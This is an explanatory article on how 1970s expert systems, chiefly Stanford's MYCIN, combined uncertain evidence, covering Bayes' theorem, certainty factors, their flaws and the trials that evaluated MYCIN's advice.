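# Uncertainty in expert systems and the end of the 1980s AI boom

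## Expert systems and the problem of combining evidence, to 1975

An expert system is a program that solves problems in a narrow field by applying rules obtained from human specialists. In the mid-1960s, a group at Stanford University began the work that led to such programs, first in chemistry and then in medicine. Expert systems became a commercial product in the 1980s, but the market for them shrank late in that decade, at the start of an "AI winter", a period of reduced funding and interest in artificial intelligence.

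Many of these programs had to draw conclusions from inconclusive evidence. A fever has many causes, and a promising rock formation often has no ore beneath it. Specialists weigh several such signs by habit and can rarely explain how, but a program needs an explicit formula. Researchers disagreed for roughly two decades about which one to use.

### Rules and the program that applies them

MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised doctors on antibiotics for bacterial infections, is the usual example of an expert system. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a retrospective chapter on the project, divides such a system into two main parts. The knowledge base holds facts and associations about the field, mostly as rules of the form "if this evidence, then this conclusion". The inference engine is the program that applies the rules, and it contains no medical knowledge.

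Because the two parts are separate, an engineer can keep the engine and replace the rules to cover another subject. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, described how his Stanford colleagues did this for PUFF, a program that interprets lung tests. They replaced MYCIN's rules about infection with 55 rules about breathing disorders. One of those rules has four conditions: at least mild obstruction of the airways, at least a mild defect in diffusion (the passage of gas from the lungs into the blood), a total lung capacity of at least 110 percent of the predicted value, and a raised proportion of air left in the lungs after breathing out. If all four hold, there is "strongly suggestive evidence", with a strength of 0.9, that the obstruction is emphysema.

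MYCIN and PUFF both work mainly by backward chaining, which starts from a question and looks for evidence that would answer it. Suppose the question is whether the patient has emphysema. The engine finds a rule that concludes emphysema and checks its first condition, obstruction of the airways. If another rule concludes obstruction, the engine checks that rule's conditions, and so on, until it reaches something no rule can supply, such as an instrument reading or a fact only the doctor knows. It then requests that item and draws the conclusions in reverse order, ending with the original question. Forward chaining instead begins with the data and applies whatever rules they satisfy. Backward chaining keeps a consultation on one line of reasoning at a time, and the doctors on the MYCIN project found they could follow and criticize such lines.

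The person who writes the rules is usually not the specialist but a knowledge engineer, a term Feigenbaum coined. The engineer interviews the specialist, turns the answers into rules, runs the program and returns with its mistakes. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* reports that the MYCIN team found it "totally useless" to ask doctors to tell everything they knew, so the team discussed particular difficult patients with them and pressed them to justify each question and decision. PUFF's rules came from 100 chosen cases in the same way. The lung specialist was sometimes surprised, and sometimes frustrated, by wrong diagnoses that followed logically from the rules he had supplied. On 150 further cases, the finished program agreed with the expert's interpretations about 90 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the disorder and on how close a match counted as agreement. That figure measures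 PUFF's agreement with an expert rather than its accuracy.

### Why some rules needed numbers

The earlier Stanford program, DENDRAL, did not use degrees of belief. Joshua Lederberg and Feigenbaum started it in the mid-1960s to work out the structure of an unknown organic compound from the output of a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules apart with high-energy electrons and records the fragments. Its rules were categorical, treating an event as either occurring or not. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter on the MYCIN project, adds that the rules were nested so that contradictory evidence never arose. Leaving out uncertainty was partly the designers' choice, since fragmentation is partly statistical and DENDRAL's model largely ignored this.

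MYCIN's developers could not make the same choice in medicine. Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline, the doctors who supplied the program's first rules, used phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to" when they described what an observation meant. Several rules could also bear on one hypothesis, some for it and some against. The team looked for a way to nest categorical rules that would remove the conflicts, as in DENDRAL, but never found one. Geology posed a similar difficulty for PROSPECTOR, a mineral exploration program that SRI International developed shortly after MYCIN. A geologist has to judge from the surface what lies underneath before anyone pays for drilling.

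The number on each rule is the specialist's estimate of how strong one piece of evidence is on its own. The program also needs a formula, called the combining function, to calculate the strength of several pieces together. Probability theory already provided such a formula.

### Bayes' theorem and the likelihood ratio

The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.75 corresponds to odds of 3 to 1. The likelihood ratio of a finding is the number of times more probable the finding is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For a disease D and a symptom S,

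likelihood ratio = P(S given D) / P(S given not D).

Bayes' theorem then takes a short form:

odds of D after seeing S = odds of D before × likelihood ratio of S.

A likelihood ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. The odds after one finding become the starting odds for the next, so a program can reason step by step and choose its next question as it goes. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Szolovits (1995), in *Uncertainty and Decisions in Medical Informatics*, notes that many early medical AI programs added scores, and that one of them, Internist, used a measure best understood as a scaled logarithm of a likelihood ratio.

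Multiplying the ratios one after another is correct only under conditional independence. Two findings are conditionally independent given a disease if, once it is known that the patient has the disease, learning of one finding says nothing about the other:

P(S1 and S2 given D) = P(S1 given D) × P(S2 given D).

The odds formula also requires the same to hold among patients without the disease. The findings can still be related in the population at large, and they usually are. Vomiting and diarrhea, for example, often occur together because the same illnesses cause both.

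Wrongly assuming conditional independence can produce a large error. Suppose 1 patient in 100 has a disease, so the odds are 1 to 99. A laboratory result has a likelihood ratio of 10, and a second finding has a ratio of 5. If the two are conditionally independent, the odds become 50 to 99, a probability of about 0.34. But suppose the second finding is only a colleague's hurried note of the same laboratory result. Taken alone, the note is evidence for the disease, and a ratio of 5 may be a fair estimate of its strength. Once the result is known, the note adds nothing, so its ratio is 1. The odds stay at 10 to 99, and the probability is about 0.09. A program that multiplies by both original ratios will report a probability nearly four times the correct value, even though each ratio is accurate for its finding taken alone.

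When two findings depend on each other, the correct procedure is to estimate one joint ratio for both. Szolovits also points out that with more than two possible diseases, "not D" is a mixture of all the others, and the ratio changes as the mixture changes. A fixed number on a rule cannot express this change. For example, a symptom might appear in 90 percent of patients with disease A, 50 percent with B and 10 percent with C. If nearly everyone without A has C, the ratio is close to 9 and the symptom is strong evidence for A. If earlier findings have ruled out C, the ratio drops to 1.8.

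### Diagnosis by computer before expert systems

Researchers had been applying computers and statistics to diagnosis since the late 1950s, well before MYCIN, usually with Bayes' theorem. The typical program took a list of diseases, assumed that the patient had exactly one of them and that the symptoms were conditionally independent given the disease, and ranked the diseases by probability. The two assumptions together acquired the nickname "Idiot Bayes" for their simplicity. In *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, Adams (1976) counted the work of F. T. de Dombal, a surgeon at the General Infirmary in Leeds, among the notable recent examples.

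De Dombal's group chose the "acute abdomen", severe abdominal pain of sudden onset, where doctors often have to decide quickly whether to operate. In a trial from January to early December 1971, published in 1972, the group followed 304 patients admitted as emergencies with pain that had begun within the past week. They entered into the computer the findings that the registrar, a mid-ranking doctor, collected on first seeing each patient. They kept the computer's answer from the clinicians so that it could not influence treatment. Most of the final diagnoses were established by an operation. The final diagnosis for 149 patients was "non-specific abdominal pain", meaning that no cause was found.

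The computer gave the highest probability to the correct disease in 279 cases, or 91.8 percent. The most senior clinician to see each patient was right in 79.6 percent of cases, and registrars were right in 77.0 percent. House surgeons, the most junior doctors, were right in 72.2 percent of the 266 cases they saw. The computer identified 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis, and the senior clinicians identified 75. The computer wrongly diagnosed appendicitis in 6 patients with non-specific pain, compared with 27 for the senior clinicians.

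The comparison put the computer at an unnecessary disadvantage. Senior clinicians often examined the patient hours later, when the signs had become clearer. The group also counted ten patients as errors who could have been excluded: eight whose illness was not on the computer's list and two for whom the doctors could not agree on the findings. Without them, accuracy was 94.9 percent. But the problem suited the method unusually well. Seven diagnostic categories covered more than 97 percent of the patients, patients seldom have two acute disorders at once, and a definite diagnosis usually came within days. Because no doctor acted on the computer's output, the trial could not show whether patients would have fared better with it. Answering that took a much larger study, *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986), which compared doctors' performance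 before and after the installation of a small diagnostic computer, with 16,737 patients in eight centres.

### Why designers turned away

Despite results like those from Leeds, the builders of expert systems did not simply adopt Bayes' theorem. MYCIN's team began with it, then switched to a numerical scheme of its own. Szolovits and Pauker, in *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited*, date a wider rejection of the older probabilistic methods to the same period, the early 1970s, and associate it with the researcher G. A. Gorry.

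Much of the reason was the number of probabilities required. Ten yes-or-no findings can occur in 2 to the power of 10, or 1,024, patterns. The probabilities of the patterns must add up to 1, so the last follows from the rest, and a program that assumes nothing about independence needs 1,023 numbers for each disease. With fifty findings, it needs more than a thousand trillion. If the program assumes conditional independence, it needs only one number per finding, or ten for ten findings. In eleven months, the busy surgical unit in the Leeds trial saw eight patients with pancreatitis, too few to estimate 1,023 probabilities.

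So a designer could have a correct model without the data it required, or a manageable model that relied on an assumption doctors knew was false in many cases. Adams judged that even the manageable model required too many estimates for most realistic applications, and that its effect on the results was often unclear. Some researchers asked experienced physicians to estimate the probabilities directly, and others replaced Bayes' theorem with different statistical techniques or with methods that didn't use probability.

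Charniak (1983), in *The Bayesian Basis of Common Sense Medical Diagnosis*, later summarized medical AI researchers' usual objections to Bayesian diagnosis. They said that it required too many numbers, that only absurd independence assumptions could avoid this, and that it could not handle a patient with several diseases. Charniak had intended to explain the limitations of Bayesian statistics but found, to his "initial horror", that they shrank as he examined them. He pointed out that strong dependence between symptoms will ruin any scheme, probabilistic or not, because the meaning of each new symptom then varies with all the others.

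Charniak also proposed a remedy for many cases in which symptoms are not independent given the disease. Hardening of the arteries, for example, can produce symptoms in the lungs, and a patient with one such symptom is more likely to have a second. The cause is an intermediate condition, left heart syndrome, in which blood backs up into the lungs. If the model includes that condition as a separate item, the lung symptoms may well be independent given it, and one extra number replaces many. Where no natural intermediate condition exists, as with a second heart murmur, he suggested a special rule for the combination. He conceded most of the objection about multiple diseases. Treating every pair and triple of diseases as a separate disease is possible in principle, but the computation is intractable.

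This answered the second objection well, but it came in 1983, when the main designs were already in use. The Stanford group also had less reason than a statistician to worry about the formula. Feigenbaum held that a program's power came chiefly from specialist knowledge and only secondarily from its method of inference; programs had to be "knowledge-rich, even if they are methods-poor". On that view, a rough combining function was acceptable in a program with several hundred good rules. Whether it was acceptable depended on how large the errors were in practice, and in 1975 nobody had measured them.

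During the boom, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) warned in *Expert Systems* that flamboyant terms like "artificial intelligence" and "expert system" had helped to create unrealistic expectations. The market collapsed soon afterwards. One possible explanation, among several, goes back to the choice described here and holds that expert systems failed because they combined uncertain evidence badly. For that to be true, the formulas must have made the advice worse often enough to matter, and customers must have given up on the systems for that reason.

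## 1975: certainty factors in MYCIN

Doctors often have to choose antibiotics before they know which organism they are treating. A laboratory needs a day or more to grow and identify bacteria from blood or spinal fluid, and a patient with bacterial meningitis can die in that time. The doctor therefore starts treatment based on the patient's history and symptoms, a few quick tests, and whatever a stained sample shows under the microscope. MYCIN advised doctors on this decision.

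*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* traces MYCIN to a Stanford group's plan for software that would check antibiotic prescriptions against records on three computers and warn of unsuitable ones. The group soon realized that such a program would need knowledge of how to choose antibiotics, and that a consultation typed in at a terminal would avoid the work of linking the three computers. Edward Shortliffe, then a medical student, developed MYCIN with the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan and the doctors Cohen and Axline. It had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978.

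*Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* reproduces a session about a real Stanford patient, though his doctors did not use the program to choose his treatment. He was 34 and had meningitis. The culture of his spinal fluid was still pending, and no bacteria were visible on the smear. After 43 numbered questions, MYCIN recommended ampicillin and gentamicin together, to cover four bacteria that might be responsible. It had to list the organisms that were likely, or dangerous enough to matter, and find a small set of drugs that covered them all, without having to name the single most likely one.

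MYCIN could use ordinary frequencies to choose drugs. Its rule for *Pseudomonas*, for example, listed the probability that each drug would work in the laboratory against a sample from Stanford Hospital, such as 0.96 for gentamicin. Most of the rules for identifying the organism lacked such data.

### The expert who would not accept 0.3

The team first intended to give each rule a probability between 0 and 1. Under one rule, if an organism is gram-positive (it keeps a violet dye), is spherical, and grows in chains, there is "suggestive evidence (.7)" that it is a streptococcus. If 0.7 is a probability, the probability that the organism is something else must be 0.3. Shortliffe and Buchanan reported in *A Model of Inexact Reasoning in Medicine* (1975), reprinted in Buchanan and Shortliffe's *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (1984), that the specialist accepted 0.7 in favor of streptococcus but would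 not accept that the same findings were evidence against it to the degree 0.3.

He was right, but his objection does not count against probability theory. Suppose one in ten such organisms is a streptococcus. Before anyone looks at the slide, the probability of "something else" is 0.9, and the findings lower it to 0.3, which is the doubt that remains. The specialist was describing how much the evidence had changed his belief, rather than the probability he ended up with. A likelihood ratio also measures this change, so the team could have met his objection within Bayes' theorem. But the theorem also needs a starting probability for every hypothesis, and some of the team preferred to ask specialists for only one number per rule.

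The philosopher Patrick Suppes, a member of Shortliffe's thesis committee, urged him to relate that number to conventional probability. Suppes also asked whether the team was modeling how expert physicians think or how they ought to think. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, the team wanted a program that reached decisions as good as an expert's and that practicing doctors could follow, rather than a model of either kind of thinking.

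### Belief, disbelief and the certainty factor

Let h be a hypothesis and e a piece of evidence. If the evidence makes h more probable, the measure of belief, MB, is the share of the existing doubt that it removes:

MB = (P(h given e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h)).

If the evidence makes h less probable, the measure of disbelief, MD, is the share of the existing probability that it removes:

MD = (P(h) − P(h given e)) / P(h).

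One piece of evidence cannot do both, so one of the two measures is always 0. The certainty factor is the difference:

CF = MB − MD.

A certainty factor runs from −1, when the evidence disproves the hypothesis h, to 1, when the evidence proves it. A value of 0 means there is no evidence or the evidence is balanced.

In the streptococcus example, the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.7. The evidence removes 0.6 of the 0.9 that was in doubt, so the CF is 0.67. The CF of the opposite hypothesis, that the organism is something else, is −0.67. This removes the specialist's difficulty, because the two CFs add up to 0, whereas the probabilities of the two hypotheses must add up to 1.

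Under this definition, a CF depends heavily on the starting probability. A final probability of 0.7 corresponds to a CF of 0.70 if the hypothesis started at 0.01, 0.40 if it started at 0.5, and −0.22 if it started at 0.9. When the starting probability is very small, the CF and the final probability are almost equal. The team used this to justify leaving out starting probabilities, because when there are many possible organisms, each one is improbable at first. MYCIN used the same scheme for yes-or-no questions, such as whether an organism is causing significant disease, but the justification fails there because one of the two answers must start at 0.5 or higher.

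Specialists seldom calculated a CF from these formulas. A few values came from published studies, such as those on the causes of meningitis at different ages, but most were a doctor's judgment and reflected more than probability. One rule gave a serious burn a CF of 0.5 as evidence for *Pseudomonas*. Other organisms also infect burned patients, but the team gave *Pseudomonas* extra weight because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. A small CF, such as 0.2, could mean either a well-established but modest effect or a doctor's weak suspicion that there was some effect. The program stored only the number, so its formulas treated all these meanings alike.

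### One consultation, step by step

Suppose a doctor consults MYCIN about an organism from a throat culture. The program treats an unqualified answer as certain. A doctor who is less sure adds a whole number up to 10, which the program divides by 10. Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, explains that using whole numbers also discouraged users from comparing these values with probabilities. If the doctor enters "gram-positive" without a number, "spherical" with a 9 and "chains" with an 8, the three conditions of the streptococcus rule have CFs of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8.

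When conditions are joined by "and", their combined CF is the lowest of the individual values, so the rule's premise has a CF of 0.8. For conditions joined by "or", it is the highest. If the rule had required growth "in chains or in pairs", and the doctor had given pairs a 3, that condition would still have a CF of 0.8.

MYCIN multiplies the CF of the premise by the CF of the rule to get the strength of the conclusion, so a premise at 0.8 and a rule at 0.7 give 0.56. This seems to have happened in the meningitis session, where a rule with a strength of 0.75 for the bacterium *E. coli* led to a conclusion recorded at 0.74. One condition of the rule was that the infection was bacterial, and a CF of about 0.98 for that premise would explain the result.

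Another real MYCIN rule also bears on the throat organism. It looks up the bacteria usually associated with the place where the organism entered the body and keeps those that agree with its stain, shape and need for oxygen. Each one that agrees receives a CF of 0.8. Suppose streptococcus is among them. MYCIN now has two supporting values, x = 0.56 and y = 0.8, and combines them with the formula

x + y − xy,

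which gives 0.56 + 0.8 − 0.448 = 0.912.

The formula follows from treating each value as the share of doubt that a rule removes. The first rule removes 0.56 of the doubt and leaves 0.44. If the second removes 0.8 of that, 0.088 remains. This assumes that the second rule removes the same share of doubt regardless of the first, which is not always true in probability theory. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) showed that the original definition of the CF was inconsistent with the combining functions.

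The result can then serve as evidence for a further conclusion. MYCIN's RULE124 has two conditions, that the culture came from the throat and that the organism is a streptococcus. If both hold, they are evidence of strength 0.8 that the organism does not belong to group D, the subtype that doctors also call enterococcus. MYCIN multiplies the lower of the two conditions' CFs, 0.912, by 0.8 to get about 0.73. Because the evidence is against group D, the CF for group D is −0.73.

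Both rules that support streptococcus use the organism's stain and shape, so the figure of 0.912 counts those two findings twice. Shortliffe had foreseen this problem, and his thesis, published as *Computer-Based Medical Consultations* (1976), required that "dependent pieces of evidence be grouped into single rather than multiple rules". The person writing the rules had to enforce this, since the formula could not detect a violation. The rule about the place of entry also conflicts with another requirement, that the CFs of mutually exclusive hypotheses add up to no more than 1. If two kinds of bacteria fit the findings, the rule gives each of them 0.8. In an internal memo of January 1976, Shortliffe noted that MYCIN's rules often broke this limit.

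### The 0.2 threshold

When MYCIN checks whether a condition holds, it treats any CF of 0.2 or less as false. Shortliffe notes that the team chose this cutoff empirically. It was mainly meant to save effort. Without it, weak evidence for a rule's first condition would lead the program to investigate all the others, often by asking the doctor more questions. That work would be largely wasted, because a premise whose conditions are joined by "and" takes the lowest CF among them, so its CF could not be higher than the first condition's.

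The threshold could change the program's conclusions, although it was not part of the theory. Two rules that each have a strength of 0.1 give a combined CF of 0.19. If another rule needs that conclusion as a condition, MYCIN treats the condition as false because the CF is below the threshold. A third rule with the same strength raises the CF to 0.27, and the condition holds.

This caused an argument within the team in February 1976. Victor Yu, the doctor writing the meningitis rules, had used strengths such as 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, so that many small clinical signs would together justify treatment. Carli Scott, a project staff member, defended him, saying that clinicians do much the same. William Clancey, then a student on the project, replied that nobody had a reliable sense of the difference between 0.05 and 0.1. He also suspected that Yu's small rules were parts of larger ones, and that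 a doctor who saw certain signs together might find the combination puzzling rather than convincing.

Jan Aikins, another member, doubted that medical science was exact enough for such fine distinctions. She added that precise numbers would invite disagreement from specialists elsewhere. Yu welcomed such disagreement. He argued that lives were at stake, so the team needed to know if a doctor on the East Coast had data against one of his values.

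Buchanan wrote during the same exchange that they all knew the CF model needed improving. Shortliffe had already outlined five alternatives in a January memo and argued for carefully considering one that included starting probabilities. The team never adopted it, partly for lack of time but mainly because MYCIN was making good decisions without it.

### The revision of about 1977

The team did change how the program weighed evidence for and against a hypothesis. The original version kept running totals of belief and disbelief, and subtracted disbelief from belief to get the CF. Since belief could never exceed 1, further supporting rules added very little once the total was high. Eight or nine rules with strengths between 0.4 and 0.8 might bring it to 0.999. A single contrary rule with a strength of 0.8 then reduced the CF to 0.999 − 0.8 = 0.199, just below the threshold. One contrary rule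 could therefore cancel any number of supporting ones, and this occasionally led MYCIN to wrong conclusions.

Bill van Melle, another member of the group, replaced the subtraction with a new formula:

CF = (MB − MD) / (1 − the smaller of MB and MD).

In the same example, the program now divides 0.199 by 0.2, which gives a CF of about 0.99. When the evidence for and against is nearly equal, the CF stays low. For example, 0.55 for and 0.5 against give 0.1, compared with 0.05 before. The formula for two values of the same sign did not change.

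The revision also let the program store one number per hypothesis instead of two. The old program had to keep separate totals for supporting and contrary evidence, because a single running difference would have depended on the order of the rules. For example, with two supporting rules and one contrary rule, each with a strength of 0.5, the running difference would have ended at 0.25 if the contrary rule came last and 0.5 if it came second. The new formula gives 0.5 in either order.

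### Many weak rules, and rules with "or"

The revision left the formula for supporting rules as it was, and *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* records two odd results of it. Mitch Model, who was studying CFs in a program for interpreting sonar signals, pointed out how quickly the combined value approaches 1. Five rules with a strength of 0.3 give 0.83, and ten with a strength of 0.2 give 0.89. Ten independent signs probably should add up to a strong case, but if they are ten readings from the same faulty instrument, a single mistake makes the program nearly certain. The Stanford group considered damping factors to slow the rise but did not build any, because the problem never became serious for infectious disease.

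The other result is that writing "or" in a single rule can give a different CF from writing separate rules. Suppose that any one of three signs, A, B or C, is evidence for D with a strength of 0.6, and that a patient certainly has all three. In a single rule, "or" takes the highest of the signs' CFs, which is 1, so the CF of D is 0.6. If an engineer writes a separate rule for each sign, the formula combines the three results into 0.94. MYCIN's rule language encouraged separate rules because it did not allow a rule whose main connective was "or".

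If A, B and C are three ways of recording the same fever, 0.6 is the better figure, but if they are unrelated signs, a higher one is justified. MYCIN's answer depended on how the engineer had laid out the rules rather than on whether the signs were medically related. The team knew that the program would have been easy to change but left it alone because they saw no clear need.

### EMYCIN

In the fall of 1974, Van Melle began testing whether MYCIN's inference engine would work with rules from another field. He used the service manual of a 1975 Pontiac to write fifteen rules for finding faults in the car's horn circuit. The engine handled them, and *Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine* cites this as support for the claim that it was general. But all fifteen rules were certain, so the experiment provided no evidence that certainty factors would work outside medicine.

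The project led to EMYCIN, which was MYCIN without its medical knowledge. The name is short for "Essential MYCIN", a phrase Joshua Lederberg suggested. EMYCIN was an early shell, an expert system emptied of its rules and used to build others. Companies later sold many such tools. The builder of a new system described the objects it would deal with and typed rules in a shorthand. EMYCIN translated the rules into English and ran them on test cases. In one sample session, a user entered a rule that a company with a payroll problem and more than 1,000 employees needs a large computer. The user didn't specify the rule's strength, and EMYCIN recorded the conclusion as definite, with a CF of 1.0.

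Van Melle (1979) reported in *A Domain-Independent Production-Rule System for Consultation Programs* that EMYCIN had been used to build systems in several areas of medicine and one of engineering. *The Emycin Manual*, by van Melle, Scott and colleagues, describes certainty values as optional, both for rules and for the user's answers. Builders who used them also got MYCIN's combining functions and threshold, which the Stanford group had chosen for infectious disease. The group thought that some fields would need a different combining function.

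Later tools copied these choices. *TMYCIN Expert System Tool* describes a small program that Novak wrote from scratch, patterned after EMYCIN. It uses the same threshold of 0.2 and also takes the lowest value for "and". According to Heckerman's *The Certainty-Factor Model*, certainty factors became the standard treatment of uncertainty in rule-based systems. They were still in common use in 1992, when Heckerman and Shortliffe's *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* recommended a method based on probability theory as a promising alternative.

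## 1976–1979: how MYCIN was tested and how much its numbers mattered

The Stanford team kept certainty factors mainly because MYCIN gave good advice. They tested that advice formally three times in the 1970s. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter of Buchanan and Shortliffe's book, describes the first two tests, which concerned bacteremia, an infection of the blood. For his 1974 dissertation, Shortliffe asked five infectious disease doctors at Stanford to review the program's advice on 15 patients, and they approved of just under 75 percent of it. A second study a little later used five reviewers from Stanford and five from other centers. Some took more than a year to return their forms, even though the study paid them a small fee. The approval rate was again about 75 percent.

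The team had wanted at least 90 percent approval before letting doctors use the program, but they did not know whether that was possible, because nobody had measured how often specialists would approve of each other's advice. The reviewers also knew they were judging a computer, and some seemed to hold it to a stricter standard than a human consultant. One wrote that the program lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is".

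### The blinded trial of 1979

The third test dealt with both problems. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) compared the program with human prescribers, and the judges were not told the source of each prescription. This blinding mattered because Victor Yu had written MYCIN's meningitis rules. A physician who did not know how the program worked chose ten patients with meningitis from the records of a county hospital. He looked for difficult and varied cases, with at least one each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis. In six of the ten, no organism was visible in the smear of spinal fluid.

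MYCIN received a written summary of each case, as did five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. The human prescribers could consult any book and take as long as they liked. The treatment the county hospital had actually given served as a tenth set of prescriptions. Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then wrote down their own choice for each patient and judged the ten prescriptions without knowing that one prescriber was a program. They rated each prescription as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable.

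Each prescriber received 80 ratings. The specialists rated MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable in 52 (65 percent), the highest score. The five faculty members averaged 55.5 percent and ranged from 42.5 to 62.5. The hospital's actual treatment scored 57.5 percent and the student 30 percent. A majority of the specialists accepted MYCIN's choice for seven of the ten patients. For the other three, MYCIN had prescribed penicillin alone, and many or most of the specialists wanted a combination of drugs until the laboratory had identified the organism.

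MYCIN also covered every treatable organism that turned out to be causing an infection. Three faculty members and the county hospital did the same, but the hospital did so by prescribing heavily. It gave two or three drugs to eight of the patients, when one or none would have been enough for six of them.

MYCIN beat the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80, and all 80 concerned the same ten patients. The trial is good evidence that the program performed about as well as Stanford's specialists on hard cases of meningitis, but not that it performed better. Yu and colleagues named the small number of cases as the study's main limitation. They had selected varied, difficult patients because a run of ordinary admissions might not have tested the program or the doctors, so the scores do not measure how MYCIN would have done with typical patients. The judges assessed prescriptions on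 paper, and no patient received treatment on MYCIN's advice.

A second analysis by Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, showed how much the judges differed. Two specialists picked at random disagreed roughly 4 times in 10 about whether a prescription was acceptable. In 37 of the 800 ratings, a judge had contradicted himself, either by rejecting a treatment identical to his own or by giving different ratings to the same treatment when two prescribers had recommended it. Some of these judges may have been reacting to the doses, which they had been told to ignore.

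Letsinger also used the judges' ratings to score the judges' own prescriptions. The judges averaged 69.9 percent, and four of the eight did better than MYCIN. They may have had an advantage, since they were free to look at the ten prescriptions before choosing their own. Even so, the result makes it hard to call the program better than the leading specialists. It also suggests that the 75 percent approval in the earlier studies was respectable, and that probably no one could have met the original target of 90 percent.

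### Rounding the certainty factors

The trial tested the whole program, so MYCIN's score could have come from good medical rules despite poor arithmetic. In 1979, William Clancey and Greg Cooper tested this by rerunning the same ten cases with less precise numbers. They rounded every rule's certainty factor from MYCIN's 1,000-step scale to coarser ones, from ten steps down to two, and compared the resulting organisms and drugs with the originals. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* gives the results. Every case in the last column is also counted in the column before it, because the therapy changed only when the list of organisms did.

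| Steps in the scale | Positive values a rule's CF could take | Same organisms and therapy | Different organisms | Of these, different therapy too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on to 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 1 | 9 | 3 |

A five-step scale was enough to keep every patient's treatment the same. This is less surprising given that, apart from rules that were certain, the most common strengths the doctors had chosen were 0.8 and 0.2, which a five-step scale leaves unchanged. The two-step scale distorts the strengths far more. It turns 0.8 into 1, which treats strong evidence as proof, and 0.2 into 0, which ignores weak evidence. With that scale, nine of the ten organism lists changed, but seven of the ten patients would still have received the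 same drugs.

Part of the explanation is that MYCIN's chains of reasoning were short and a rule's premise was often fully certain, so errors had little chance to grow from one step to the next. Many conclusions also came from a single rule, so MYCIN did not have to combine certainty factors from several rules. The treatments were more stable than the organism lists because one antibiotic covers many bacteria, so a program can add or drop an organism and still arrive at the same prescription.

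The last reason has to do with infectious disease rather than certainty factors. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* concedes that if MYCIN had needed to name one best diagnosis, there would have been reason to doubt its choice. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the same book, says the numbers were good enough to sort hypotheses into rough groups, such as high, medium and low, but not to rank those within a group. It adds that the medical experts never needed more than four or five degrees of strength.

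The experiment supported the team's view that the content of the rules mattered more than the exact numbers attached to them. Clancey and Cooper did not change the function that combined those numbers, so the experiment did not test it. Rounding moves some numbers up and others down, so its errors partly cancel, whereas counting the same evidence twice always makes the case look stronger than it is. Suppose two rules with strengths of 0.6 rest on the same finding. MYCIN combines them into 0.84, although counting the finding once would give 0.6. Rounding both strengths to 0.5, as in the most drastic rounding in the experiment, lowers the result only to 0.75. Double counting causes the larger error in this example, but the comparison could not reveal it because it was present in every run.

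### Could each rule stand alone?

Project members had already argued about this assumption in February 1976, in the dispute over Yu's many small certainty factors. Clancey said that MYCIN was insensitive to changes of up to 0.2 in a rule's strength, provided the number stayed above the 0.2 threshold. Yu replied that this was "certainly" not true of the meningitis rules. The 1979 results support Clancey's claim, at least for treatment. A five-step scale rounds a strength of 0.05 to 0 and 0.15 to 0.2, yet the drugs didn't change for any of the ten meningitis patients.

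Clancey worried more about modularity, which means that a program can apply a rule whatever other information it has and however it established the rule's premise. Modularity was a large part of the appeal of expert systems because it let a specialist add or correct one rule without studying the several hundred others. When many weak rules have to add up to a total just above a threshold, their author is tempted to correct the total by adjusting one number, which then depends on all the others.

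Carli Scott, who summarized the discussion for the group, reported that Yu did not do this. He had worked out a scale that suited the threshold and the combining function, and assigned every rule a value on it. If the program gave a bad answer, he looked for missing medical information rather than changing the numbers. Clancey welcomed this but still had doubts about the small rules.

Jan Aikins wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without harming the performance of Yu's system. Yu thought this would be easier than adding a bacteremia rule, because the meningitis rules had definite reference points. He wrote that a newcomer's bacteremia rule would probably make the program malfunction. He thought rules were easy to add to MYCIN but hard to justify, and that the difficulty appeared only when the program began to recommend the wrong drugs.

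In early March Clancey wrote a memo on the subject and changed his mind about where the fault lay. His example was a program that decides whether to carry an umbrella. It has three rules about whether it will rain today:

- a forecast of a 20 percent chance of rain is weak evidence for rain (0.1);
- summer is strong evidence against it (−0.9);
- many clouds are weak evidence for it (0.1).

Each number seemed reasonable to Clancey. But on a cloudy summer day with a 20 percent forecast of rain, MYCIN's formula gave −0.71, near certainty that it would stay dry, while he would have said 0.5 in favor of rain. He gave clouds and that forecast far more weight in summer, when they are unusual, than in winter, when they are common and mean little. The revised formula that MYCIN adopted the following year gives about −0.88, which is even further from his estimate.

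The rules looked modular but were not. Clancey admitted that he had long assumed that "because a rule looks like a discrete object it is necessarily modular". A set of rules passed his test only if the formula gave every combination that could occur together the same number the expert would give after seeing all the findings at once. Ten rules form 1,013 combinations of two or more, so checking them all would bring back most of the work that had led the team to avoid probability tables.

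Clancey concluded that the size of the numbers was not the problem. A very weak rule might even be more likely to be independent of the others, since its author would probably have given it a higher number if its finding meant something in combination with others. His remedy was to group dependent findings, as Shortliffe's thesis had already required. Clancey said he had read the thesis several times over the previous year without appreciating this point.

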